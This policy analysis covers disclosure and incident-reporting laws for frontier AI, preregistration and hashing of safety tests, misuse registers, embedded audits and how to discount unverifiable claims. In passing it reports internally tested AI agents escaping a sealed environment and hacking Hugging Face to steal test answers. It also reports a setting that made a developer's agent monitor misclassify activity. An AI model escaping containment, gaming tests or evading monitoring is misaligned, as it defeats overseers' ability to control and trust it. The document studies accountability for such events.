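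Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the published and full versions.

### New York and the European Union

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's law, including the definition of a reportable incident. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed whistleblower protections and a yearly independent audit. They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

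New York is stricter in some respects. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to describe their methods "in detail". The state's financial services department can also write further rules, so, unlike California's emergency office, it could ask for more information without a new law.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A code of practice published in July 2025 adds deadlines for these reports and lists what developers should include in the model report they send to the AI Office when they release a model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign.

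The developer must explain in the model report how it uses the model, including to build and test other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both the code and SB 53 for not specifying which details of internal use developers should disclose or make public.

The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

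The table summarises the main reports under the three laws.

| Report | Who receives it, and when | What the public sees | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework and transparency reports | Anyone, on the developer's website; a transparency report is due by the model's release | The documents, with redactions | The attorney general, by investigating |
| California: risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Nothing | The office, but it receives only a summary |
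| California: critical safety incidents | The same office within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 | The office reviews the reports |
| New York: all of the above, from January 2027 | Financial services department instead of the emergency office; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | The same published documents; anonymised totals from 2028 | The department and the attorney general |
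| EU: model reports | AI Office, by the model's release | At most a summary | AI Office, which can also test the model |
| EU: serious incidents | AI Office and sometimes national authorities, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Nothing automatically | AI Office |

Illinois has gone further on verification. Its governor signed a similar law in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

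### A data theft under the three laws

Suppose a customer uses a leading model to break into a German insurer's network and copies a million people's records. The customer directs each stage of the attack, nobody is hurt, and the developer discovers the theft and bans the account. In California, the developer would have to report the theft only if it fell into one of four categories:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and a person dies or is injured. The customer only used the model.
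- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The harm here is too small, and a person was overseeing the attack.
- The developer loses control of the model and someone dies or is injured. Nobody was.
- The model itself deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If there was any deception here, the customer was responsible for it.

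The developer would therefore have nothing to report to California. New York uses the same four categories, so the developer would have nothing to report there either, even after January.

In the EU the developer would probably have to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and the protection of personal data is one of those rights. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and 15 days for other violations of fundamental rights. But the developer might argue that it couldn't tell whether the customer had obtained the records, since models sometimes exaggerate their success. The duty would also be less clear if the victim were a Mexican tax office, which EU data protection law doesn't normally cover.

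The public would not learn of the breach even from a report to the AI Office, and none of the three laws requires the developer to warn the insurer. EU data protection law requires the insurer itself to report the breach, but it can do so only once it knows about it.

California's definition also excluded a more alarming event. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing internally had escaped a sealed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It also reports that an official from the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

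Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four categories require serious actual harm. The fourth might have applied, but officials would first have had to establish that the agents had been deceptive and that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An incident report should help to establish both. Even a compulsory report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

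### False claims and selective ones

General consumer law covers a wider range of safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said a test had found the detector to be 53% accurate. A developer that invented a success rate for its misuse filters could face a similar case.

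In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that the state's false advertising laws could apply to Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. A developer might argue that a threat report isn't an advertisement, but Nike had made a similar argument about its statements.

Federal securities law prohibits false statements of important facts to people buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. Investors who sue must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Opinions, such as "the risk is very low", are harder to challenge. But the US Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about share offerings that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. A developer that called a risk very low without running the tests investors would expect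 might therefore have misled them.

A misleading selection of true cases is harder to challenge. Suppose a developer truthfully describes ten operations that it caught early but leaves out one in which the victim told it about a large theft. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth does. If the developer had written that it catches nearly all serious misuse, the missing case would help show that the statement was misleading. If it wrote only that it had stopped these ten operations, an investor would have to show that the report implied something more.

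Someone would also have to find the case a developer left out. New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud, accusing it of publishing one trial of Paxil in young people and holding back others. GSK settled in 2004, so no court decided whether that selection was illegal. But the attorney general could at least identify the missing trials, which would be much harder with misuse cases.

### Enforcement and federal opposition

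California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, notes that OpenAI made binding security commitments to his office when it restructured in 2025. Bonta also said he was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with consumer protection and other general laws. These commitments and laws may allow him to act even though SB 53 didn't require the attack to be reported.

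Mission Local's September account mentions no penalty under SB 53. It quotes the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

The federal government has tried to stop state regulation of AI but has not overturned these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Cooley advised developers to keep complying until Congress or the courts act. In August 2026, KPMG still described the laws' future as unclear.

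California may expand its own rules first. OpenAI's leaders opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, but after the attack the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September the governor ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including wider incident reporting and compulsory independent verification (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 others, also argues that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the 13 has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

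### Would compulsory reporting do harm?

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes federal opposition to fears that overregulation will slow AI development. Today's incident reports are too short and too rare to burden a large company much, but a broader reporting duty could. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse covered 832 banned accounts in a year, or about 69 a month. A full report on each would take up investigators' time and overwhelm officials with minor cases. Quarterly totals, with details only for the worst cases, would take far less work.

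A more serious objection is that reporting duties can discourage developers from looking for misuse. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors less will have less to report. Even China's broader reporting rule applies only to misuse that providers detect, according to the Future of Life Institute. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem with risk assessments. If a company must report what an assessment finds but can decide how thorough to be, it has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

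They suggest setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company isn't punished for finding a problem. Lawmakers could treat misuse the same way by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, so that a developer that didn't look for misuse would also be breaking the law.

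## What would a developer have to publish for these claims to be checkable?

A developer could make a safety result checkable by registering its test plan in advance and accounting for every run afterwards. For misuse cases, which it can't plan, it could record each investigation when it opens and let an outside auditor check a random sample of the records. Either way, the developer could withhold dangerous or private details from the public as long as somebody independent can see them.

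### A plan before the test and a list of every run

Most of the standard for safety results is inferred from medicine. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes some of the same measures in a code of eight principles for safety researchers.

| What the developer publishes | What it prevents | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A dated plan naming the test, model version, main measure and pass mark | Choosing the measure or moving the pass mark after seeing the scores | Medicine (trial registries); Navaie also proposes preregistration |
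| A list of every run, including failures | Publishing only the best run | Medicine (the FDA's files); Navaie also wants failures reported |
| Reasons for any change to the plan | Quietly switching to a measure that succeeded | Medicine (the CONSORT guideline) |
| The result by a fixed date, whatever it is | Endless delay | Medicine (the 2007 US law) |
| Outside repeats of results chosen by lottery | Mistaken or invented results | Published proposal (Navaie) |

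Suppose a developer wants to show that its filter blocks at least 95% of requests for help with hacking. It plans to test one named version of the filter on 500 new requests, and the filter passes if it blocks at least 475. If the filter really blocks only 94% of such requests, it has about a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the developer runs the test five times with fresh requests and publishes only the best run, the chance that the published run is a pass rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Readers who could see all five runs would probably notice that the filter failed most of them.

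Repeating an AI test costs far less than repeating a drug trial, so the temptation to repeat it and report only the best result is greater. Developers also have a good reason to run the same test hundreds of times while building a model, which is to find faults. A list of all those runs would make the important ones hard to find. The developer could instead publish the number of development runs and say in advance which run will count. That run would use the version it intends to release and questions it held back during development. Drug companies similarly separate early trials that look for a suitable dose from later ones meant to prove that the drug works.

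Pass marks need more care in safety testing than in medicine, because the developer usually hopes to find no effect. A trial with too few people will probably miss a real effect, which hurts a drug company hoping to show a benefit but helps a developer hoping to show no uplift. Suppose 20% of people can complete a dangerous task without a model and 40% can with it. A trial with 20 people in each group would miss that difference about 70% of the time at the usual 5% significance level.

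A stricter significance threshold makes this problem worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts medicine's rules for trials to studies of what people can do with AI, sets the threshold at 0.5% for new claims. This reduces false discoveries, but a developer applying it to this trial would miss the uplift more than 90% of the time. The guidelines also emphasise the range of effects consistent with the data, which is a better basis for a safety claim. Before the trial, a developer could name a level of uplift and promise to call the model safe only if the whole range fell below it.

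Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the largest risks. Publishing a test plan in advance would make a developer that calls a risk "very low" name the result that would change that judgment. It would also expose some bad tests early, though it couldn't fix them. If Anthropic had published its staff survey in advance, readers could have seen that the lowest available answer covered everything below 50%.

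### What published scores leave out

Developers often omit details that others would need to check even the results they do publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that gathers test results from many sources and puts them in one format. It covers more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models, on tests of both ability and safety. Each card shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

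The team found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the wording of the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings could explain many of these disagreements, but readers can't tell without knowing what the settings were.

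The cards use information that is already public, so they require little extra work from developers but can't reveal a test that a developer ran and never mentioned. Reuel and colleagues leave the task of recording test plans in advance to separate preregistration systems. If such a registry existed, a card could link each score to the plan for that test.

### Proving that a secret plan existed

A developer may have good reason to keep its plan secret. A plan for a biology test could describe steps in making a weapon, and published test questions can leak into a model's training data. The developer can instead publish a hash of the plan, which is a short digital fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from a file.

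One common formula, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, however long the file is. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a tiny change to the file is obvious. Nobody has published a practical way to reconstruct a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to write a second file with the same hash. A developer could use it as follows:

1. The developer writes its plan and adds a long string of random characters. Without these, an outsider who guessed the wording could try every pass mark from 80% to 99% and see which one produced the published hash.
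2. It lodges the hash with a registry that records the date and that the developer can't alter.
3. It runs the test.
4. It releases the plan and the random characters, either to everyone or only to an auditor. Whoever receives them can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the registry.

This technique is standard in cryptography, but medicine does not use it for trials. Navaie proposes a related use, in which researchers publish hashes of their data and code so that others can detect later changes.

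A matching hash proves that this exact plan existed when the registry recorded it, but not that it was the only plan. A developer could register hashes for 20 plans with different pass marks, run the test, and reveal only a plan whose pass mark the model had met. To prevent this, the registry could list every entry under the developer's name and require the developer to reveal all the plans by a fixed date, at least to an auditor. Readers could then treat any plan not revealed by that date as a failed test.

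The hash also can't prove that the developer wrote the plan before running the test. The developer could run the test first, write a plan to suit the results and then lodge the hash. An outsider can make this much harder by drawing the test questions at random from a large pool after the registry has recorded the hash. Even then, a matching hash is no evidence that the test was well designed or that the developer reported the score honestly.

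### Deciding what to withhold

Secrecy is easier to abuse if the developer alone decides what is too dangerous to publish. Navaie proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder". The last column applies the ladder to a test of a filter meant to block requests about biological weapons.

| Level | What the researchers release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, test procedure and overall results | The main measure, pass mark, number of runs and share of requests blocked |
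| Public with redactions | The same material without dangerous details, with a logged reason for the gaps | A full report without the harmful requests |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders | The requests themselves, so that a biosecurity group can repeat the test |
| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the material once the risk falls | Details of a weakness, after the developer has fixed it |

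A committee would decide on each restriction, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. They would record who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction would prevent it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. The public would see the level, the kind of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the committee members' names. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a new committee would review it, with at least half its members not having served on the first.

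This procedure suits a biology protocol better than a trade secret. Navaie intends the ladder to cover commercial confidentiality too, but the committee's questions are about misuse and harm, and a company could truthfully answer that publication would harm only its profits. Charnock and colleagues, writing about models used inside companies, suggest that in such cases a developer could publish relative figures or a general summary, for example of how much computing power it devotes to internal use, and give the exact numbers to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

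### A register of misuse investigations

The 2026 proposals deal mainly with research and with developers' internal systems, so the standard for misuse cases relies more heavily on inference.

| What the developer provides | What it would reveal | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A private register entry when an investigation opens | Cases that the developer later chose not to publish | Medicine (registration before the results are known) |
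| A published rule for choosing cases | Whether the developer left out a case that met its own rule | Medicine (naming the main outcome in advance) |
| Minimum fields for each of the six claims in a case | Which claims have evidence behind them | Medicine (standard registry fields); Navaie proposes minimum fields for reports by teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses |
| Totals by category | The denominator for the published cases | Medicine (a complete list of trials) |
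| Follow-up after fixed periods | Whether the misuse stopped | Medicine (the reanalysis of Study 329 also counted harm as patients came off the drugs) |
| An outside audit of a random sample | Whether the entries are accurate | Navaie proposes this for research; applying it to misuse is an inference |

Investigators would have to record each case when they open it, before the developer knows whether it will reflect well or badly on the company. If they waited until the case closed, they could leave out the embarrassing ones. Recording every automated flag would be impractical, so a case could count as open when a person decides to look into a flag or tip. Under that rule, OpenAI would have recorded the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting.

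The rule for choosing which cases to publish should leave the developer little discretion. Anthropic already gives banned cyber accounts a risk score from 0 to 100, so it could promise to publish every case that scores above 80 and a random tenth of the rest. If the police or a victim asked it to hold a case back, Anthropic would log the exception and a date for reconsidering it.

The entry below is invented and uses the earlier example of a data theft from a German insurer.

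| Field | Private register entry | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 4 March 2027, after an automated alert; no outside tip | Month, and how the case began |
| The event happened | Customer's chats include commands run on the insurer's servers; insurer confirmed on 9 March that someone copied about a million records on 27 February | Theft of about a million records from a European financial company, which confirmed it |
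| A particular actor did it | Payment details suggest one person acting alone; low confidence; name and evidence on file | Unidentified individual, low confidence |
| The model helped, by some amount | Model wrote 41 scripts; customer directed each stage; similar tools are free online; uplift not measured | The same, without the scripts |
| The developer stopped it | Banned three accounts and warned the insurer on 5 March, six days after the theft | The bans came after the theft |
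| The safeguards worked | Model refused 12 of 310 harmful requests; alert came eight days after the first one | The same |
| A trend exists | One of 38 network break-ins opened this quarter, up from 31; new detector since 1 February, so the totals aren't comparable | The same |
| Follow-up | After 30 days: customer had returned once and lost the new account in two days. After 180 days: insurer had found the records for sale | The same |
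| Publication | Risk score of 84, so the rule requires publication; insurer asked to remain anonymous | Published under the rule; victim's name withheld at its request |

A typical threat report might describe this as a disrupted theft. The entry credits the developer with finding the customer and warning the insurer, but it also shows that the model refused only about 4% of the harmful requests. Readers can tell that the ban came too late even if the insurer isn't named.

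The register would contain sensitive information about many people, including some who had done nothing wrong. Staff could refer to people by case number and let the auditor read the evidence only on the company's premises. If investigators cleared someone, they could delete the personal details but keep the entry, so that the total remained correct. The developer could also merge very small categories in its public totals, because "one weapons case in Iceland" might identify somebody.

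Attackers would read the totals too. If a developer reported no investigations into a particular kind of fraud, criminals might conclude that it couldn't detect that fraud. Using broad categories and delaying publication by a few months would make the totals much less useful to them. The developer would not need to publish the signals that trigger an alert.

Keeping the register would cost a large company little. Entering the 832 accounts in Anthropic's cyber study would take 416 hours at half an hour each, less than a quarter of one employee's year. Ten times as many accounts would occupy two or three employees for a year. Following up on cases and independently repeating safety tests would cost more, which is one reason to repeat the tests only for randomly chosen results.

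### Checking the register by lottery

Suppose the register has 600 entries for the year and an auditor checks a random sample of 60 against the underlying evidence. If the developer has misdescribed 30 of the 600, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it has misdescribed only six, the chance falls to about 47%. A random sample is therefore likely to catch frequent misdescription but could easily miss a single serious case, so the auditor should also read every entry with a high risk score.

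The developer would publish a hash of the whole register before the auditor draws entries to check, so that it couldn't rewrite or delete the chosen entries afterwards without detection. Navaie proposes lotteries for the most important safety claims partly to stop laboratories from avoiding checks on their strongest claims. Such checks seem rare at present. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. The sample was tiny, and one person judged all the papers.

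A sample drawn from the register can't include investigations that staff never entered. To find these, the auditor would start from other records, such as banned accounts, outside tips and referrals to police, and check that each serious one led to an entry. Financial auditors also check both that recorded sales took place and that actual deliveries were recorded. For the theft of Mexican government data, an auditor could have started from Gambit's report and looked for matching entries in Anthropic's and OpenAI's registers. The dates those entries were opened would have shown whether either company knew about the attacker before Gambit contacted it.

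A developer could still keep its register short by looking less hard for misuse. The auditor could test for this by opening accounts, imitating known kinds of misuse in harmless form, and counting how many led to an investigation. If the developer caught 12 of 40 imitations in one year and 24 of 40 in the next, much of a rise in its real cases could reflect better detection. As with capture-recapture, the results would also give a rough estimate of the total number of real operations, if the imitations were as hard to find as the real ones. Publishing the detection rate would help candid developers, because readers could see that a company with many cases was looking harder.

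METR has already done something similar with a developer's monitoring of its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found a single setting that made Anthropic's system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor that activity. METR thought an outsider without detailed knowledge of the company's systems would have struggled to find the flaw.

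Auditors would also have to check the content of the entries, because staff can fill in every field without providing useful evidence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, a short document describing the model, and 376 had fields about safety. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and did not explain how anyone had tested it. An auditor can catch this by comparing a sample of entries with the original evidence, whereas a program that checks for blank fields would miss it.

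### Reviewers inside the company

Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which outside reviewers work inside the company with access similar to that of employees who assess the same risks. The US nuclear regulator similarly keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. Reviewers on site can question staff, test live systems and notice when a document leaves something out.

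They also have less need to take secrets away with them, which matters because attackers target reviewers too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

The first embedded assessments were small. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people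 and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence, because reviewers who see more confidential information have more to leave out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. Sixteen days later, METR published a much better-informed assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

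METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and it listed important evidence it couldn't discuss. It also disagreed with the company publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can see that METR was willing to dissent, but they have to take its word for much of the evidence.

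Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and to keep editorial control over them. A developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and it would have to say which recommendations it would adopt. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn that the review had taken place. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but a company would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were worst.

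Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Rotating reviewers, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, would reduce this problem, although few people have the necessary expertise. Rotation would not stop Anthropic from ending a voluntary arrangement. Only a law or a binding contract could do that.

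METR is under less financial pressure than a firm that relied on audit fees would be. It raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it also accepts model access and usage credits from the companies it assesses, and they could withdraw these. Even an unpaid reviewer may give the company a say in the text. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment, Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

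### Who pays and who can block publication

The table compares the proposals with what METR's new access to Anthropic has produced so far. The last row is an inference, not a published proposal.

| Approach | Who pays | Who can block publication | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure ladder (Navaie) | Mostly the researchers or developer; funders could pay for some outside checks | A committee, but it must log what it withholds | Results, and a signed reason for each gap |
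| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Mostly the people who build and maintain the tool | Nobody can block a card, but developers can withhold the data | Scores, with warnings about missing details |
| Embedded assessments as proposed (Charnock and colleagues) | Developer and reviewer both commit staff; no payment that depends on the result | Nobody; developer may make narrow redactions | A detailed report every quarter and the developer's response |
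| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 (METR) | METR's funders, with equipment and workspace from Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but not METR's main conclusions | The conclusions, some of the evidence, and a list of important gaps |
| Misuse register with a random audit | Developers, through a shared fund | Nobody; police or victims could ask for a delay | Totals, cases chosen by rule, and the auditor's error rate |

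An auditor has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. If all the large developers paid into a shared fund instead, the people running the fund could choose the auditors, and no developer could dismiss an auditor for finding too much.

A developer that adopted these standards alone would take on extra work and publish its failures while its competitors kept theirs private. Navaie expects this problem and suggests that conferences, funders, regulators and large buyers require the standards. Medical editors could insist on registration because researchers needed their journals, but an AI developer can publish a system card on its own website. Large customers probably have more influence, because a bank or a government department could refuse to buy a model unless its safety results had a registry number.

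## How much should a reader discount a claim that cannot be checked?

Until developers publish records like these, readers have to decide how far to believe claims made without them. They can quantify that decision with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer reports that a new safeguard passed its test. Before reading the report, a reader thinks the safeguard is as likely to work as not, odds of 1 to 1. The developer publishes a favourable result 90% of the time when a safeguard works and 30% of the time when it doesn't, because the developer can rerun the test or switch to a more lenient measure.

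1. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3.
2. Multiplying the starting odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1.
3. Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

The report should therefore raise the reader's belief that the safeguard works from 50% to 75%, which still leaves a one in four chance that it doesn't.

In the second case, the developer must publish every result. A working safeguard still passes 90% of the time, but a failing one passes only 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 18, so a pass raises belief that the safeguard works from 50% to about 95%, while a published failure lowers it to about 10%. The favourable report might be identical in both cases, but it is stronger evidence in the second because a bad safeguard would seldom have produced it.

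Nobody knows the real publication rates for AI safety tests, but the invented rates are close to those for antidepressant trials. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 such trials from the FDA's files. The FDA considered 53 of them positive, and 52 of those appeared in journals. Of the 52 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, ten were published as positive and another five had summaries that concluded the drug worked. Readers saw a favourable account of 98% of the successes and 29% of the failures, a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. Of the 67 trials with favourable accounts, the FDA considered 52 (78%) positive.

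### What silence implies

Silence can be stronger evidence than a favourable report if readers know that the developer ran the test. In the first set of invented figures, a developer stays silent 10% of the time if its safeguard works and 70% of the time if it fails. The likelihood ratio is therefore one-seventh, and silence lowers a reader's belief that the safeguard works from 50% to 12.5%. Silence was even stronger evidence of failure in the antidepressant trials. Journals never published 28 of the 105 trials, and 27 of those had failed.

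If readers don't know whether the developer ran a test, as in Dye's model, silence is much weaker evidence that the safeguard fails. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer ran one, whether or not the safeguard works. A developer with a working safeguard is then silent 55% of the time (the 50% when it ran no test, plus a tenth of the rest), and one with a failing safeguard is silent 85% of the time. After silence, a reader's belief that the safeguard works falls only to 39%. A registry of planned tests would remove the doubt about whether a test was run.

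The starting belief also matters. The table uses the same invented figures for three readers who begin with different opinions of the safeguard.

| Belief before | After a favourable report the developer was free to withhold | After a pass it had to publish | After silence about a known test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 67% | 2% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 56% |

A sceptic and an optimist can both reason correctly about a voluntary report and still reach different beliefs, 25% and 96%. They disagree much less after the compulsory report. Readers can also get the starting belief wrong by counting the same doubt twice, as when someone starts at 20% because companies exaggerate and then assumes, for the same reason, that 30% of bad safeguards get good reports.

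### When the number of tests is unknown

The 30% in the first example can arise without dishonesty. If a failing safeguard has a 5% chance of passing a single test, it has about a 30% chance of passing at least one of seven. With ten tests, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The next table shows how confident a reader who starts at even odds should be that a safeguard works after one published pass, if the developer may have run other tests without reporting them. It assumes that a working safeguard passes each test 90% of the time and that the tests are independent.

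| Tests run | Chance that a failing safeguard passes at least one | Belief after one published pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |

Tests of the same safeguard usually overlap, as the outcomes in Study 329 did, so the chance of at least one lucky pass in ten tests would be between 5% and 40%. A reader who knows that ten tests were run can also ask for a stricter standard. If each test gave a failing safeguard only a 0.5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one lucky pass in ten would fall to about 5%.

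When a developer publishes only some of its results and readers know how many it left out, they can calculate the range its true success rate must fall in. If it ran ten tests and published four, all good, the other six could all be bad or all be good, so the true success rate is between 40% and 100%. This range holds whatever the developer's motives, as long as the four published results are accurate.

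Only one of the 28 unpublished antidepressant trials was positive. If developers withheld results in the same way, the six missing tests would include about 0.2 successes on average. The best guess would then be about 42%, and the middle of that range, 70%, would be a poor one.

Readers can't set a useful lower limit on the success rate without knowing how many tests the developer ran. Four published successes out of 100 tests show only that the rate is at least 4%. If the developer had published nine successes out of ten tests, the rate would be between 90% and 100%, and few readers would need to worry about the missing result.

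Statisticians have a similar worst-case limit for the average size of an effect. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, describe and extend a formula that Copas and Jackson published in 2004. When all the studies are equally precise, the formula gives the exaggeration that would result if only the most favourable results had reached readers:

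greatest exaggeration = σ × φ(z) ÷ p

Here p is the share of studies that were published, and σ is the typical distance between one study's result and the true average. z is the point on the bell curve that cuts off its top share p, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. If half the studies are missing, the worst case is that readers have seen only the top half, whose average is about 0.8σ too high.

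Suppose ten published tests find that a filter cuts harmful answers by an average of 12 percentage points, and that σ is 10 points.

| Unpublished tests | Greatest exaggeration | Smallest true reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 points | 10 points |
| 10 | About 8 points | 4 points |
| 90 | About 18 points | None |

The filter still looks useful if ten tests are missing, but not if 90 are. The limit doesn't account for ordinary sampling error, so the true effect could be a little smaller still. The 2004 formula is also valid only if precise studies are at least as likely to be published as imprecise ones. Hu and colleagues found that some common patterns of selection violate this condition, and they worked out a broader limit for those cases.

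### How statisticians correct for unpublished studies

Statisticians use selection models to estimate the actual amount of exaggeration, rather than its worst-case limit. These models estimate how much more likely some results were to be published than others, then give extra weight to the kind that tends to go missing. If journals are ten times as likely to publish strong results as weak ones, each published weak result represents ten times as many studies as a published strong one. In a hypothetical literature with 30 strong results and five weak ones, 86% of the published results are strong. Counting each weak result ten times gives 30 strong and 50 weak, which lowers the strong share to 38%.

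The hard part is finding out that the factor is ten. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) describes two ways to estimate it. The first requires other researchers to have repeated a whole set of published experiments. If publication didn't depend on the result, an original experiment and its repeat would be interchangeable, so a strong original with a weak repeat should be as common as the reverse. If there are 40 pairs of the first kind and four of the second, strong results were ten times as likely as weak ones to get published.

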